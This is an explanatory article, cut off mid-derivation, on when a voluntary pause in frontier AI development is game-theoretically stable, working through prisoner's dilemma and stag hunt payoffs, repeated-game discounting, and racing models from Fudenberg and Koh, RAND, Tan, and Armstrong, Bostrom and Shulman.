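# When a Voluntary Pause in Frontier AI Development Is Stable

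## What it means for a voluntary pause to be stable

A voluntary pause in frontier AI development is a period in which the companies that build the most capable AI systems stop building more capable ones without being legally required to. Supporters usually argue that the systems are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them. But a company that stops while its rivals continue loses ground to them, and may not make the world any safer.

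In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described this difficulty at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to the Nonzero newsletter article *Which AI Titan should you root for?* He added that a pause by one company, or even by the whole West, would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

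At a separate session, which the World Economic Forum has transcribed, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good and would take some coordination. Amodei, who thought AI might surpass people at everything within a year or two, said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries", by which he meant China, were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

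Some retellings leave out Amodei's confidence about rival companies. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, a report from the same week, includes his remark about enforcement without it. The report also attributes the line "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world" to Amodei, but the Forum's transcript and a second one, Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), both attribute it to Hassabis. The omission matters here because Amodei made two claims, one about states and one about companies, and the claim about companies was optimistic.

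If the companies agreed to stop, would each of them do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it? *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), examines the closely related question of when profit-maximizing firms can slow their research to a safe pace without government intervention. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Amodei and other industry leaders had endorsed a slowdown in September 2026.

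### Pausing, pacing and racing

In the model, each of two firms chooses a speed of development between zero and one, and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparation, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one.

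A firm that is racing develops capability at speed one. A firm that pauses develops at speed zero, so its capability stays where it is, but it keeps earning money from its existing products and can restart whenever it likes. Once the frontier has reached the threshold, a firm that is pacing develops at speed g, the speed at which safety advances. Unlike a paused firm, it is still developing better models.

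People in the industry care about the difference. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "pace" development. Fortune (2026) reported that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause."

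A pause also differs from an exit because a company that pauses can restart. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure may cost too much. This is a reasonable assumption to study, but it leaves out the threat to restart, and much of the case for a stable pause rests on that threat.

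A pause is voluntary if no state or court forces the companies to comply. They may comply entirely out of self-interest rather than goodwill. Such a pause is called stable, or self-enforcing, meaning that no participant gains by breaking it, given what the others will do in response.

Whether a pause is stable is a separate question from whether companies that are already racing can reach one, and from whether it would be good for the world. A pause might hold once every company had joined and still never begin. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models care about disaster only because it would end their own profits, so they may race in conditions where the public would much rather they stopped. A pause could also be very stable because it spared a few established companies the cost of competing, and still leave their customers worse off. The analysis that follows does not settle whether a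 pause is desirable.

### Why a single round ends in racing

In the simplest useful model, two companies each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are profits in arbitrary units, with any risk of disaster counted in. The first number in each cell is company A's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

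If company B pauses, company A earns 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A earns 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. So A gains 1 by racing whatever B does, and it doesn't need to guess B's intentions. B is in the same position. Both therefore race and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both paused.

Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither company would gain by switching strategy while the other does not. Mutual pausing is not an equilibrium, because either company could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing while the other pauses. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both paused than if both raced.

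A promise to pause, made before the round, therefore changes nothing by itself. Both companies would break it, even though both would prefer the outcome they promised.

### What repetition changes

AI companies make this decision repeatedly. Suppose they play the same round over and over, with no known last round, and after each round they see what the other did. Each company can then base its choice on its rival's past actions. The simplest such strategy is the grim trigger, in which a company pauses as long as everyone has paused and races forever after any breach.

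Whether this keeps the pause stable depends on how much each company values profit in later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit of profit received next round. A unit received two rounds from now is worth δ². If r is the discount rate per round, then δ = 1/(1 + r), so a company that discounts at 20 percent a round has a δ of about 0.83. An impatient company has a high r and therefore a low δ.

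A company that keeps to the pause earns 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A company that breaks it earns 4 once, and then 1 in every later round, because its rival has started racing and will not stop:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the pause is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, or

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

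The numerator is what a company gains in the round when it breaks the pause, and the denominator is how far its profit falls afterwards, from 4 to 1. At δ = 0.5, keeping the pause is worth 6 and breaking it is worth 5, so the pause holds. At δ = 0.2, keeping it is worth 3.75 and breaking it is worth 4.25, so the pause doesn't hold.

A threshold of one third is easy to meet, since a company would fall short only if it discounted at more than 200 percent a round. But the threshold depends on the payoffs in the table, which are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 21 instead of 4, or seven times as much as pausing together, the required δ would rise to 18/20, or 0.9. A company that discounts at 20 percent a round has a δ of 0.83, so it would then cheat. The discount factor also has to cover the chance that there is a next round. If this company sees only a 30 percent chance that the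 contest will still be open next round, its δ falls from 0.83 to 0.25, and it would cheat even under the original payoffs.

A threat can keep a rival from resuming development only if the rival believes it, so a stable pause also needs threats that would be worth carrying out. Suppose a company vows to give its best models away free, ruining itself along with everyone else, if its rival ever resumes. If the rival believed this, it would never resume, and the arrangement would be a Nash equilibrium, because the company would never have to act on its vow. But if the rival did resume, the company would be better off racing than ruining itself. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium because it also requires that threats and promises still be worth carrying out when the time comes. The grim trigger meets this standard because, once a race has begun, a company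 that expects its rival to race forever earns 1 a round by racing and 0 by pausing.

### Why a stable pause may never start

Perpetual racing is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. If both companies race in every round regardless of what happened before, neither can gain by pausing, however patient it is. So at any δ above one third, either racing or the pause can persist, though both companies would prefer the pause.

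The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also has a range of danger levels in which racing and pacing are both equilibria. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, one firm is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival's strategy is to catch up and then pace, the leader can slow down, wait, and be safe from then on. But if the rival's strategy is to race no matter what, a leader that slows down is safe only briefly and loses its lead. Against that rival, slowing until the rival catches up and then racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

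The gap is only about 1.5 percent, but that penalty for restraint is enough to deter a firm that only maximizes profit. The leader cannot bring about the better outcome by setting an example, because the result depends on what its rival was already going to do.

### When the temptation is smaller

So far racing alone has been the best outcome a company could hope for. Change that one number from 4 to 2 and leave the rest alone:

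| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A now prefers to pause as well, because pausing gives it 3 and racing gives it 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because racing gives it 1 and pausing gives it 0. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, even in a single round, so a mutual pause can be stable without threats or patience.

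This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter leaves his post only because he fears that someone else will, not because he wants to cheat the others out of the stag.

Unlike in the first table, A's best choice here depends on what it believes B will do. Let q be the probability A assigns to B pausing. A's expected payoff is 3q from pausing and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing, so pausing is better when q is above one half. If q is slightly below one half, A will race even though it has no wish to exploit B, and B may be reasoning the same way. Reassurance can work here, although it could not in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, a credible announcement that raises q from 0.4 to 0.6 moves A from racing to pausing.

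The Davos remarks do not show which table the speakers had in mind. Transformer called their position a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. That description fits the stag hunt equally well, because in both tables a company prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1 and would be foolish to pause by itself. The games differ in what a company does once it is sure that its rival has stopped. Taken literally, Hassabis's answer to Chang fits the stag hunt, because he was speaking of a world in which all the others were willing to pause, but advocating a pause is much easier than keeping one. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that either case can arise. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, the problem becomes "coordination,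 not competition," because a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

### Where the models come from

Economists were modeling research races long before AI companies existed. In a typical model, several firms pursue the same invention, the reward depends heavily on who gets there first, and each firm decides how much to spend on research, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. Economists use these models to work out how much the firms will invest, and how that changes with the number of competitors, the size of the prize and the distance between the leader and the firms behind. The two-company table leaves all of this out. It has no lead and no finish line, and it treats "race" as a single choice, although a real company can choose how fast to go.

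According to Fudenberg and Koh, the earliest models, by Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), reduced each firm's strategy to a single investment choice and related the speed of research to market structure. Reinganum (1982) let effort vary over time, but each firm committed to its whole schedule in advance. The change that matters most for a pause came with Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987), whose firms watch one another's progress and respond to it. These models introduced preemption, where a firm moves early to shut a rival out, as well as leapfrogging and the discouragement of firms that have fallen too far behind. A grim trigger makes no sense in a model where firms fix their plans at the start, because a company has to be able to see a breach and change course in response.

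In these older models, a rival's research hurts a firm only by taking away the prize. The AI models add a disaster that hits every competitor, whoever caused it. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. It arrives at a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it happens given that it has not happened yet. This danger affects a company's calculations much as extra impatience would. If the hazard rate is constant, a profit due at time t has weight e^(−(r + λ)t) instead of e^(−rt), where r is the company's discount rate. Unlike r, λ depends partly on what the rival does. A company that races to the frontier puts its own future profits at risk along with its rival's, and one that stops may still face the danger if its rival continues.

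## Danger against reward: which game the companies are playing

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt above differ only in the payoff to a company that races while its rival pauses. That payoff rises with the prize from racing alone and falls with the danger. Several researchers have separated the two and asked how much danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt.

### How likely disaster has to be

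The simplest model is in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If neither builds one, both get 0. The first side to build one gains V if it keeps control of the AI, and the other side loses V. With probability p, the first side loses control and both sides lose D. If both decide to build, each has an even chance of being first.

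A side can then expect the following:

- (1 − p)V − pD if it races alone
- −pD if both race, because the even chances of V and −V cancel
- −(1 − p)V − pD if it pauses while the other races

If its rival pauses, a side does better by pausing too whenever racing alone is worth less than 0, which happens when

p > V/(V + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The table shows the payoffs when V is 1 and D is 9.

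| Chance of losing control | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | 0 | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |

The post responds to two people who think a race is unavoidable. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, which would make any arms-control equilibrium "extremely unstable." Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison, because a country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, while on the safety advocates' own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as firing it. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%." By the formula, that is right only for someone who thinks disaster is no worse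 than victory is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a side whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing.

The fear of losing does affect how much trust a pause requires, though. Let q again be the probability that the rival pauses. At a 12 percent chance of disaster, a side that pauses avoids a loss of 0.20 if the rival also pauses, but gives up 0.88 if the rival races, so it should pause only if q is above 81 percent. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, the required q falls to 44 percent. A mutual pause is therefore an equilibrium when the danger is just above the threshold, but a little suspicion would end it. Racing also increases suspicion. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race, and that advocates of racing may also overestimate the prize.

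The threshold depends mainly on the ratio of D to V, which is open to dispute. One commenter on the post noted that a leader who expects superintelligence to abolish aging may see victory as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. For that person V could be as large as D, which puts the threshold back at 50 percent. The author granted that the heads of AI companies might well think this way.

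The assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good also fits companies less well than it fits hostile states, because a company that comes second in AI may still have a decent business. If the loser gets 0, with D still nine times V, both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause at any chance of disaster below about 5 percent, so they miss no bargain by racing. The paper calls this case a deadlock.

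So far only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a reply to a reader, the author dropped that assumption and found that mutual pausing becomes the only equilibrium when p is high enough, because a side that joins a race adds a second source of danger. Suppose the two AIs fail independently, and let m be the chance that a loser's misaligned AI (one with goals its makers didn't intend) gets far enough to cause the disaster. Joining the race then raises the chance of disaster by (1 − p)pm and improves that side's odds of winning by an amount worth (1 − p)V. Pausing is therefore the best reply even to a racing rival when p is above V/(mD). If D is nine times V and m is one half, that threshold is 22 percent. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10 percent and a stag hunt when p is between 10 and 22 percent. Above 22 percent, each side pauses whatever the other does. If both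 AIs would fail for the same reason, the second adds less danger and this last range shrinks.

### A head start against a shared cost

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research organization RAND, reach a similar split using a different model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their players are two countries, each choosing either a baseline or an accelerated path toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can substitute for human thought on most economic and military tasks. One of the two is certain to reach AGI, so the cautious choice is closer to pacing development than to pausing it.

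The first country to arrive receives F and the second receives S. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost H on both, which stands for loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

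(0.5 − x)(F − S) > H

The left side is the value of a head start. Suppose F is 10, S is 2 and x is one quarter. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, and being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the head start is worth 2. Each country's expected payoffs then depend on the shared cost:

| Shared cost H | Both cautious | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Cautious alone |
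|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

At a cost of 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. At a cost of 3, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. A cautious country in this model still has an even chance at the prize if its rival is also cautious, so accelerating only improves its odds. In the LessWrong model, a side that races alone gets a prize that nobody would have had if it held back, so the temptation to race is larger and takes more danger to offset.

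Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning interim returns along the way. Let a be the chance that it arrives in any given round. Keep the prizes above and the shared cost of 1, at which a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country earns 1 a round while both are cautious and 0.8 while both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1.2. Under a grim trigger, caution holds if

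1 + 0.2(1 − a)/a > 2a + 0.4(1 − a)

The left side is the shared cost avoided plus the income that a race would erode, and the right side is the one-round gain from breaking away. With these numbers, caution is stable if the chance of AGI arriving is below one half and unstable if it is above. An agreement can therefore break down because companies become more convinced that AGI is close, even if nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous it is.

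Other actions, such as sabotage, can make things worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

### When more danger does not deter

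*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the risk of a disaster, however large, need not stop a sensible company. In its model, two players compete to deploy AGI first. The leader must invest and wins the prize if the system turns out to be safe, while the follower invests nothing and gets whatever share the leader leaves. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss, so that loss cancels when a player compares leading with following.

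Suppose the leader invests 1 and wins a prize of 10 if the system is safe, the follower gets no share, and each player loses 20 if there is a disaster. If safety and disaster are equally likely, the leader expects 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 and the follower expects −10. Each player would therefore rather lead, even at an expected loss. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change this choice, because it lowers both payoffs by the same amount. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region," and it widens as the disaster grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar result when firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

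The shared cost also cancels out in RAND's model when one country is already accelerating, although Tan presents the cancellation as a contrast with RAND's result. Both countries then bear that cost whatever the other does, so only the head start affects the other's choice. The two models differ in the alternatives each player considers. Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival will deploy if this player doesn't, and so compares only leading with following. RAND's countries can also both hold back. In the example above, mutual waiting would give each player 0, which beats both −6 and −10. Tan's result therefore explains why danger alone won't end a race once each side assumes the other will race, but it doesn't show that a pause would break down if each side expected the other to keep it.

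The cancellation also requires the danger to stay the same when only one company stops. If each company adds its own danger to the total, as in the last version of the LessWrong model, a company that stops makes itself somewhat safer even when its rival continues.

### Leaders and laggards

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how costly a loss of control must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves each side's own interest. Their players are states, one of which may be ahead. A state that pauses puts safety first and cannot cause a catastrophe, while one that races gains speed but has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. They base that figure on surveys of experts. Here too, a moratorium only delays the prize, because the contest continues even if both states pause.

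They measure the cost of losing control in multiples of the value of a safe win. A second variable, the winner's advantage W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A third, σ, stands for technological uncertainty. A state keeps to a mutual pause if the cost is at least

(W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

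Putting the paper's own settings into its formulas for two evenly matched states gives these thresholds:

| Setting | Cost above which each keeps a mutual pause | Cost above which each pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, which the researchers call the world of trust. Above 8.9 times, neither needs to trust the other. A smaller advantage for the winner or greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds.

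When one state has a lead, the two differ in how willing they are to pause. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader would then keep to a mutual pause however small the harm from losing control, and would pause even against a racing laggard if that harm exceeded 1.4. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it races, so it keeps to the pause only if the harm exceeds 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome the researchers call subversion. A moratorium needs the consent of both, so it requires a harm above the laggard's threshold, which is more than twice as high as it would be at parity.

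The finding about uncertainty supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, and σ only determines how closely the result follows the states' capabilities. The formulas therefore show that a pause is easier to sustain when speed has less effect on who wins. They don't include a case in which the states hold back because superintelligence may be impossible.

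The researchers also argue that the perceived danger of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But public worry is weak evidence of how a government weighs that risk against supremacy. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay about the work, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the dangers.

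### How far two firms go before they stop

In the models so far, players choose between two speeds. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* is closer to the companies' situation because its two firms advance continuously and decide when to stop. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and neither can restart after stopping. The hazard rate rises as the frontier advances and falls to zero once both firms have stopped.

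A firm whose rival is standing still has to decide whether to develop for a moment longer. Progress would raise all its future profits by some proportion, but it also risks losing all of them. The firm should stop once the hazard rate, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, is at least as high as the proportional gain over the same time. If another year's progress would raise profits by 30 percent, the firm continues when the hazard rate is 20 percent a year and stops when it is 35 percent. Its discount rate does not affect this comparison, because the gain and the danger apply to the same stream of future profits.

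The rule yields two limits, and in every equilibrium the frontier ends up between them. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced from its starting point, leaving the firm in effect a monopolist. The ceiling is where a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and had just stopped for good.

The race cannot pass the ceiling, the level at which the danger of going further outweighs the gain even against a rival that has stopped for good. If one firm stops there permanently, the other sees this at once and stops too. Each firm knows it can end the race this way, so neither has a reason to go further. The argument fails if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop.

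The frontier reaches at least the floor because, in this model, a more advanced rival never lowers the proportional gain from a firm's own progress and may raise it. So the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

Between the two limits, a plan for both firms to stop together short of the ceiling is unstable. Either firm could let the other stop and then continue alone, knowing its rival can never respond. Below the ceiling, the gain from doing this exceeds the danger. Only two kinds of outcome are stable: either one firm stops first and the other goes somewhat further, or both stop together at the ceiling.

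Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a contest. Each firm's prize grows at a rate b with its own technology, and the firm receives a share of that prize that depends on how far ahead it is. A number c measures how steeply the share rises with a lead. For two firms that are level, the proportional gain from progress is b + c/2. The first term is growth in the prize, and the second is profit taken from the rival. Let b be 0.3 and c be 1, and let the hazard rate at technology level t be 0.2e^(0.4t). The ceiling is where the hazard reaches 0.8:

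t = (1/0.4) ln((0.3 + 1/2)/0.2) ≈ 3.47

A firm whose rival is still at zero gains b + c/(e^(ct) + 1) from further progress. This gain shrinks as the firm's lead grows, because it already has most of the market, and equals the hazard at a level of about 1.91, which is the floor. With these numbers, if one firm has the role of stopping first, it waits until the ceiling and both stop there. The two stop at different levels only in steeper contests, where c is above about 1.8.

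It helps to work out what the firms lose by this. If they could bind themselves to stop together, neither would gain share from progress, so their profits would grow only at the rate b. They would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, at a level of about 1.01, well below even the floor. At a discount rate of 0.1, that plan is worth about 10.5 times a firm's initial profit per unit of time. Stopping at the very beginning is worth 10, and stopping at the ceiling is worth about 7.3. The danger accumulated along the way is very different too:

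| Where the frontier stops | Technology level | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint stop | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

These parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured their counterparts in the AI industry. The gap between the rows arises because neither firm can threaten to start again, so both pass the point at which they would have preferred to stop. This happens without bad faith, and even though both firms know the hazard exactly and see everything.

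In this model, more danger always means an earlier stop, and the firms stop at once if the hazard begins at 0.8 or higher. This depends on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped, for example because existing systems remain hazardous. A firm then faces the current hazard whether or not it stops, and further progress adds only the increase. It stops when its proportional gain is no greater than λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is growing. A constant hazard, however severe, never stops the race because λ′ is zero. Raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere prolongs the race, because firms that are already likely to lose everything have little left to protect. In the contest above, λ′/(r + λ) can never exceed 0.4, while two evenly matched firms gain 0.8 from further progress, so the race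 no longer has a ceiling.

### When companies disagree about the danger

All of these results assume that the players know, and agree on, how dangerous the technology is. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions as a limitation of their model, and Roussel and colleagues leave asymmetric beliefs to later work. In practice, estimates vary. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei told Axios, in *Amodei on AI* (2025), that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly."

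The estimates also measure different things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study in which 272 researchers gave a 12 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030, and more than 20 percent without efforts to reduce the risk. They counted as a catastrophe any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A company might survive such an event with its profits intact, in which case it wouldn't be a disaster as these models define it. And a general forecast averages over futures that include ones in which people are careful, whereas the models use the probability of disaster if companies race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this distinction. Its main calibration uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which a common rule binding every company would reduce to 5.8 percent. Starting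 from 25 percent, the rule would reduce it to 3.8 percent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

The same paper cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of disaster were 5 to 10 percent. The LessWrong threshold is 10 percent for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, so researchers' estimates fall on both sides of it.

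Some people who run or advise AI companies put the danger lower still, or give it less weight. Google DeepMind's chief AI officer said the odds of extinction were "not zero" but rejected Musk's prediction, as Fortune reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) identified Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as the strongest voices at a major company against existential concerns. It also quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out." But Pichai has also called the underlying risk "pretty high" and argued that humanity is more likely to rally against it as it rises, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

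The skeptics have a reasonable case. There is no scientific way to determine the odds of disaster, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, and a pause would delay the technology's benefits. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent, and thinks disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, should race. At that probability, the LessWrong model gives a prisoner's dilemma, or a deadlock if second place is tolerable. The disagreement is about the facts of AI rather than the game theory, so a better model of races won't settle it.

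One skeptical company can also undo a pause among worried ones. Suppose one company believes the chance of disaster is 20 percent and its rival believes it is 2 percent, with D at nine times V for both. The rival expects 0.80 from racing alone and will race whatever the other company does. The worried company is well inside the stag hunt, so it would pause if its rival did. But if it knows the rival will race, it expects −1.8 from racing and −2.6 from pausing, so it races too.

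The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* similarly fails to hold if the firms disagree about the hazard. A firm that thinks the hazard is a quarter of the level in the example would place its own ceiling at 6.93, twice as far out. If its more worried rival stopped at 3.47, the less worried firm would carry on alone to about 5.4. The frontier stayed at the ceiling in the example because a firm that stopped would cause its rival to stop too, and the worried firm could no longer do that.

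Agreement about the danger isn't enough either if each company believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. In Tan's model, this belief adds a "saviour premium" to the value of leading, equal to the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference in the chance of safety. In the earlier example, where a disaster means a loss of 20, a company that gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 percent gains an extra 2 from getting there first. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the companies that fear it most may have the strongest reason to hurry. They may be sincere, since even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that everyone would prefer restraint to a race,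 but concedes that this argument weakens if the participants discount existential risk or believe they can control advanced AI.

### Whose losses count

For a company that counts only its own profits, the ratio of D to V is much lower. Suppose a company is worth 1 today, would be worth 10 if it won, and would be worth nothing after a disaster. Winning gains it 9 and disaster costs it 1, so the ratio is one to nine instead of the nine to one behind the 10 percent threshold. By the LessWrong formula, the company should keep to a mutual pause only if the chance of disaster is above 90 percent.

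The thresholds for states are just as hard for such a company to meet. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the loser of a winner-take-all race gets zero, and so does a company wiped out by a disaster. The company therefore counts the cost of losing control as 0, far below the 1.6 that a mutual pause between equals requires when σ is 0.1. At a cost of 0, the pause would hold only if W were no higher than about 0.39, meaning that the second-place company earned at least 61 percent as much as the winner.

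Companies may give some weight to society's losses, since the people who run them would die in the same disaster as everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that if firms gave any weight to those losses, pacing would be easier to support and both firms would race forever under fewer conditions. Executives who state a probability of doom don't reveal how much weight they give to society's losses when investors and rivals are pressing them to continue.

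## How much the winner takes

While every company keeps to a pause, nobody's lead changes. A company that secretly carries on for three months gains three months on its rivals, so its incentive to cheat depends on how much that time is worth. In a winner-take-all contest, it may be worth the entire market. If rivals can catch up and customers switch easily, it brings in some extra sales for a while.

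The value of a lead depends on how much better first place is than second, and on how far a lead improves the chance of coming first. The second quantity is the contest sensitivity, k. In a common formula, the logit contest, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^k. Suppose two companies are level, the prize is worth 100, and one of them gains three months by cheating:

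| k per month | Cheater's chance of winning | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.075 | 56% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 32 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50 |

In the earlier example from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's share of the prize rises with its lead, and c measures how steeply. Halving c from 1 to one half lowers the ceiling from 3.47 to 2.53, and the chance of disaster by the time the firms reach it from 78 to 58 percent. If c is zero, the firms stop exactly where they would have stopped by agreement, with a 22 percent chance of disaster, so all of the excess danger in this example comes from competition for a larger share.

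### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that the winner takes everything. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

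A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, e can also represent how much the winner takes. If coming second is worth 60 percent as much to a company as coming first, its e is 0.4.

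In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the gain is εse/μ.
- It was going to win one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work. That costs ε/n.

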